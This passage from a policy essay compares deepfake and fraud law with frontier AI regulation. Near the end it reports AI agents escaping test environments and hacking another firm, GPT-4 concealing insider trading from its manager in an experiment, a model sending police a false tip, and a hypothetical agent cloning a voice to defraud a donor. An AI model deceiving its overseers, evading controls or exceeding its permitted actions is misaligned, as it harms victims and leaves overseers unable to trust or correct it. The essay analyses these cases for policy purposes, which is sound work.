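Laws against deception suit cloned voices because the harm has four features. A fake call does no harm until somebody believes it. The damage from each deception is limited, for example to the $40,000 that a clerk sends. Someone can often correct the lie or compensate the victim, although a correction may not come before an election. And the victim survives and can sue. More dangerous uses of AI lack some or all of these features.

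| | Fraud run by AI agents | Cyberattack | Help with a biological weapon | Finding a weakness in encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must somebody believe something false? | Yes | Only in some attacks, such as a fake email asking for a password | No | No |
| Does the harm come in limited units? | Yes, but there may be a great many | Usually, though not if it hits a power grid | No, one release could kill thousands | No, one weakness can expose everyone who relies on the method |
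| Can anyone correct or compensate it? | Mostly | Partly: a hospital can restore its files but can't recall stolen records | No | Partly: new encryption protects future messages, not copied ones |
| Can a victim sue? | Yes, if she can find the fraudster | Yes, but the attacker is often abroad | Some survivors could, but no defendant could pay | Only if she learns that somebody read her messages |
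| Does a law against deception apply? | Yes | To some attacks | No | No |

The last row covers only laws against deception, but regulation of use can prohibit other acts too. Breaking into computers is a crime in most countries whether or not the intruder lies to anyone. Supporters of regulating use can therefore still have a rule against cyberattacks, but they need a different prohibited act for each danger, and it is hard to name one for encryption.

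### Fraud and hacking in bulk

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps on its own, makes the fraudster's call to 100,000 campaigns, charities and small firms, cloning a different boss's voice each time. If one in 200 pays $40,000, the losses come to $20 million. Each call is an ordinary fraud that existing law covers. But if police have time to investigate only ten of the 500 losses, each victim is less likely to see anyone punished. Checks by banks, phone carriers and voice-cloning services cope better with the volume, because software can do much of that work.

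Hacking is changing in a similar way. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers connect software designed for authorised security testing to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to commercial ones. The software searches exhaustively for weaknesses, learns immediately from its failures and costs little to run.

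The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agency's head, Richard Horne, had made the same point three weeks earlier, saying that AI lets attackers exploit vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Defenders use AI too. The project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month.

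This is good evidence for relying on the people under attack to defend themselves. A rule on what American developers may release wouldn't have taken open models away from these attackers, while a hospital that installed its updates would have been safe from most of them. But the evidence covers past attacks that used models anyone could get. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's next warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), concerns the progress of the most advanced models.

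### Biological weapons and broken encryption

Laws on biological weapons apply before any attack takes place. A 1972 treaty bans developing and stockpiling them, and in the United States possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon can bring life imprisonment. Those rules apply to the person who makes the weapon. A rule against deception would not cover a chatbot that helped that person, because the chatbot would have deceived nobody, and more accurate advice would make it more dangerous.

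Some developers already treat this as a practical problem. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such a weapon.

Most of Shavell's conditions favour advance rules for dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, survivors would struggle to trace it to a chatbot's answers, and a regulator would supervise only a handful of companies. The exception is knowledge, because developers understand their models better than regulators do. A duty to test models and report the results would narrow that gap.

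The strongest argument for leaving voice cloning alone, that the toolmaker can't tell good users from bad ones, also applies to biology. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may ask the same question. But answering the wrong person could do far more harm in biology. Suppose a filter turns away 20,000 legitimate questions a year, each costing a researcher $100 in lost time, or $2 million in total. The filter is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion pandemic by one in 100,000, which prevents $10 million of expected harm, but not if it lowers the chance by one in ten million, which prevents only $100,000. A court judging a voice-cloning site can at least count past frauds, but nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted pandemics.

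Encryption has even less to do with deception. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, working independently on unreleased models, had discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that parts of the internet rely on. The weaknesses have existed as long as the encryption methods have. They don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies say they aren't an immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

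Nobody in this story misrepresented anything. Neither company had put the models on the market, so a law that takes effect on a model's release wouldn't have applied. The usual remedy for a false clip is to publish the truth about it, but publishing the truth about these weaknesses would help attackers exploit them.

The permanent fix is downstream, because everyone who uses the old encryption has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Users have time to replace their encryption partly because two companies looked for weaknesses before release and withheld the details. Those companies consulted closely with the government, but a less careful company might have chosen differently.

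### Where to put the defence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who examined 78 election deepfakes, make the general case for downstream defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and think ordinary institutions can adapt to it. A model that writes a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is marketing or an attempt to steal passwords, but a mail filter can check the sender, the links and a thousand similar messages. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore improve the filter and the software behind it, which also stops attackers who don't use AI.

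They also warn against restricting powerful models to a few companies. If only three companies may offer such models, a fault in one model affects a large part of the economy, and defenders outside those companies have worse tools. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

Supporters of rules for the most advanced models, usually called frontier models, reply that society can't recover from everything. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), gives three reasons for acting before harm occurs:

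1. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to get more out of a model.
2. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, through open release, theft or imitation.

They propose safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for the most advanced models. All three reasons also apply to voice cloning, but they matter more for the most advanced models because the worst possible outcome is more severe. A voice-cloning tool that turns out to be more convincing than expected leads to more frauds, each of which a bank can refund.

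*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) defends advance rules against the objection that they would give the lead to a rival country. Abiri points out that leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that abandons safety rules for speed gains a few months, while the added danger remains. He thinks deregulation would remove the model tests and checks on synthetic DNA orders that help keep biological weapons out of most people's reach.

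The same figures are a problem for Abiri. If rivals catch up within months, a rule that keeps a capability off the American market only delays it. The value of the delay depends on what people do with it. Six months would be very useful to a bank replacing its encryption, but less useful against a biological weapon if nobody spent the time stockpiling vaccines or screening DNA orders.

DNA screening is a downstream defence too. A firm that sells made-to-order DNA can refuse to make a dangerous sequence, regardless of who requested it or which model helped. So biology doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument outright, but it leaves less room for error. A company can restore its computers from a backup after a cyberattack, and most attackers will gain only partial access, whereas a single failure may be enough to start an outbreak of a contagious disease.

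The two camps differ less on current policy than in their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, adverse event reporting and whistleblower protection. These measures make up much of California's law on frontier models.

### Charging developers for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants lawsuits to play a larger part in preventing AI catastrophes. A company has little financial reason to worry about a harm so large that the company could not pay the damages, or that nobody would be left to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

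Suppose a company releases a model with a flaw that has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected cost is $1 million, but no company could pay $1 trillion. The same flaw has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $20 million accident instead. If a court adds $1 billion to the damages for that accident, the company faces an extra expected cost of $1 million, equal to the expected cost of the disaster to everyone else. It then has a reason to spend up to that much on preventing the disaster.

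Weil would combine this with strict liability for harms from frontier models and with compulsory insurance. An insurer that might have to pay a billion dollars would inspect the developer's safety work before issuing a policy.

The method has trouble with larger risks. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the award for the accident would have to be $100 billion, which most companies couldn't pay either. A court would also have to estimate the probability of an event that never happened. The billion-dollar award in the example is fifty times the damages, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the actual damages or more would be constitutional.

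Weil's proposal also depends on a smaller accident happening first. A badly controlled agent will probably break something minor before it breaks something important, but a model that helps with a biological weapon may cause no smaller accident beforehand. Weil accepts that liability isn't enough on its own when there are no earlier harms that can be compensated.

### What the frontier laws require

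California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It is much milder than SB 1047, the bill that Howard and Ng opposed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU's AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
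| Who must obey | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | The same thresholds | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include those trained with more than 10^25 operations |
| Before release | Publish a safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | The same, and file a statement of ownership with the state | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, and secure it against theft |
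| After an incident | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Begins in January | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

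None of these laws bans a capability. The two American laws mainly require large developers to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The EU goes further and requires providers to reduce the risks they find as well as describe them. A voluntary EU code lists four risks its signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Harmful manipulation is the closest that frontier AI law comes to covering deepfakes.

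The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the final version drops that ban. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* lists the remaining differences from California's law, including faster reports, a new state office with rulemaking power, and no protection for whistleblowers. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

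#### What counts as catastrophic

SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk", which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. Legislators folded an earlier draft's separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into this one, according to a California Assembly analysis. The law therefore covers capabilities only as foreseeable causes of catastrophic harm.

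The serious crimes on the list include "theft by false pretense", the crime committed in the call to the clerk. Passing the $1 billion mark would take more than 25,000 losses of $40,000, and a court would have to treat them all as one incident. Losses reported in all the 2025 FBI complaints that mentioned AI totaled $893 million. Voice fraud therefore remains a matter for ordinary fraud law unless it grows enormously.

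The definition has gaps for more dangerous capabilities too. It covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight, so it seems to exclude a criminal who closely supervises a model while it breaks into a bank, or one who uses a code-breaking method that a model discovered. The incident-reporting requirement is also narrower than it sounds. A loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" in California only if it kills or injures someone. In July 2026, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), hundreds of AI agents escaped their test environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. SB 53 seems not to have required a report unless the agents had deceived OpenAI to get past its controls or a catastrophic harm followed.

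Part of SB 53 is a rule against deception by developers. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Like defamation law, this rule works because a court can compare what a company said with what it knew. But a company can comply with the rule and still have a dangerous model, as long as it is honest about the danger.

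Older consumer laws may serve a similar purpose. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Three days earlier, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other non-profits had sued five AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. The non-profits are seeking court orders rather than damages, so their case doesn't depend on finding a victim with measurable losses. Both suits are at an early stage.

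#### Regulating the company

Ball's deepfake proposal leaves developers alone, but for frontier AI, he and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced systems, chosen by a measure such as annual spending on AI research. They think a threshold based on training is a poor guide to danger, partly because a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it work longer on each question. Many risks also depend on how a company behaves, including whether it protects its models from theft and how it uses them before release.

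The encryption findings fit this proposal well because they came from tests inside two large companies, on models that no customer had used. A duty on the company to handle such discoveries safely would already apply at that stage, while a rule triggered by release would come too late.

A rule that covers only developers that spend heavily would miss a small firm with a specialised biology model, and it can't reach a foreign developer that publishes its parameters and has no American business. SB 53 combines a computing threshold for the model with a revenue threshold for the company. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

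#### Whether Washington will override the states

For now these state laws stand. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 is subordinate to federal law under its own terms.

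In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a House draft of one of the two plans Congress has considered (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, it would also bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording distinguishes between regulating capability and regulating use. It would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave laws against spreading deepfakes in force. Minnesota's nudification ban would be harder to classify because it governs who may offer a tool, not how anyone develops it.

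In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that it would create a duty of care for developers, let the government block the release of some models judged unsafe, and override state AI laws. A company could challenge a block in court. The bill would be a clear example of capability-based regulation. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September, and they still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard, but not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

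### What deepfake law teaches legislators

Some people who want strict rules on deepfakes are concerned about the more dangerous capabilities that may follow. They worry that if legislators get used to acting only after someone is harmed, and to holding the user responsible but not the developer, they may do the same with a model that can help make a weapon. By then, no agency will have learned to test models, and developers will be used to thinking that misuse isn't their responsibility.

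There is some evidence for this worry. The White House framework of March 2026 recommended that states not penalise developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models. The recommendation covers more than fake media, but the reasons for it, such as developers' inability to tell dishonest users from honest customers, come mostly from harmless tools. Ferguson's comparison of a review generator with a pencil would sound odd for a product that gave advice on growing viruses.

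Miotti and Wasil hope that much of what they propose for deepfakes will also be useful elsewhere. One example is checking the identity of customers who rent computing power, which others have recommended in several contexts. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that identity checks could help prevent theft, fraud and misuse of AI. A cloud company that already checks its customers' identities because of a deepfake law could also help investigate a cyberattack.

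Voice cloning doesn't need a large model, so a capability rule strict enough to stop it would have to apply to almost every developer, which is also what opponents fear. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves out graduate students with a free voice tool. Lowering the threshold enough to include them would burden thousands of small projects, and inspectors would spend their time on paperwork about products like audiobook software when they should be examining a handful of very dangerous models.

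Overly broad laws on fake media could also weaken frontier AI laws in court. Rules on voices and pictures restrict expression, and judges have struck down several of them, adding to the case law that a frontier developer can cite. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A developer might use that ruling against a duty to publish a safety framework. California would make the good but untested argument that testing a model for help with weapons is a factual matter and takes no side in a political controversy.

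Legislatures have so far written different rules for different harms. The EU put disclosure duties, a ban on nudification tools and the systemic-risk duties in the same statute. California passed SB 53 a year after its election deepfake laws, with different definitions and for different companies. Ball's two positions are consistent because he thinks the harms differ. The precedent argument is most persuasive against broadly worded rules, such as a shield from liability for all developers against all misuse, or a duty on all developers to prevent it. A shield that named voice, image and video tools would set much less of a precedent for biology.

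### When an agent lies and nobody meant it to

Deepfake laws mostly assume that a person decides to deceive, but AI agents make that assumption less reliable. Suppose a volunteer on the mayoral campaign tells an AI agent to collect the outstanding pledges by Friday. The agent clones the candidate's voice from her speeches, calls a donor posing as her, and gets him to pay $5,000 by falsely saying that the money will fund the campaign's minibuses to the polls.

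Most elements of fraud are present, including a false statement, reliance and a loss, but knowledge and intent are missing. The volunteer didn't know about the call, the developer had never heard of the campaign, and the law doesn't treat software as a person capable of intent.

Models have behaved like this in experiments. Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 act as a stock trader for an imaginary firm. They pressured it to make money and gave it an inside tip, though the firm's management disapproved of insider trading. The model often traded on the tip and then hid the real reason from its manager, though nobody had told it to lie. Outside the laboratory, the suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund includes an incident in which an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police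 a false tip about an unsolved murder, something a person could face charges for doing knowingly.

Several existing rules don't need an intent to deceive:

- **Negligent misrepresentation.** In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay about C$650 after its website chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected that.
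- **Consumer protection.** The FTC can act against a misleading commercial practice without proving that the company meant to mislead.
- **Consent to calls.** If the agent rang the donor's mobile with an artificial voice and without his consent, the call probably broke the Telephone Consumer Protection Act even if every word was true.

These rules could get back some or all of the donor's money. They wouldn't support a fraud conviction, and perhaps they shouldn't, because the volunteer did nothing that most people would call dishonest. Minnesota's election deepfake law also depends on intent. It would be just as hard to use if the agent had published a fake confession by the rival candidate, because the campaign wanted to win but hadn't decided to spread a fake.

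A knowledge requirement may reward people for not checking what their agents do. A campaign manager who reads the agent's call records will find the lie and be liable if she lets the agent carry on, but if she never opens them, she can truthfully say that she didn't know. A recklessness standard makes this defense harder to use, because ignoring an obvious risk can be enough for liability, but somebody then has to prove that the risk was obvious to her.

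Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, suggest a way round the problem in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They would judge an AI system's conduct by an objective standard and hold the people who design and use it responsible for taking reasonable care. This approach resembles the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's lies on the job, even if the employer knew nothing about them. The campaign would owe the donor $5,000 for its agent's lie, which seems fair, since the campaign chose to use the agent and has his money.

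Reasonable care is harder to define for the developer. The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* held that knowing a model makes mistakes isn't negligence in itself, and the same reasoning could apply to knowing that agents occasionally lie. A claimant would have to name a precaution the developer omitted, such as making the agent say it is an AI at the start of each call. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act already requires providers to design for that disclosure, regardless of anyone's intent.

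An agent can also deceive its own developer. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. That period doesn't begin if the deception goes undetected, so the rule depends on the developer's monitoring.
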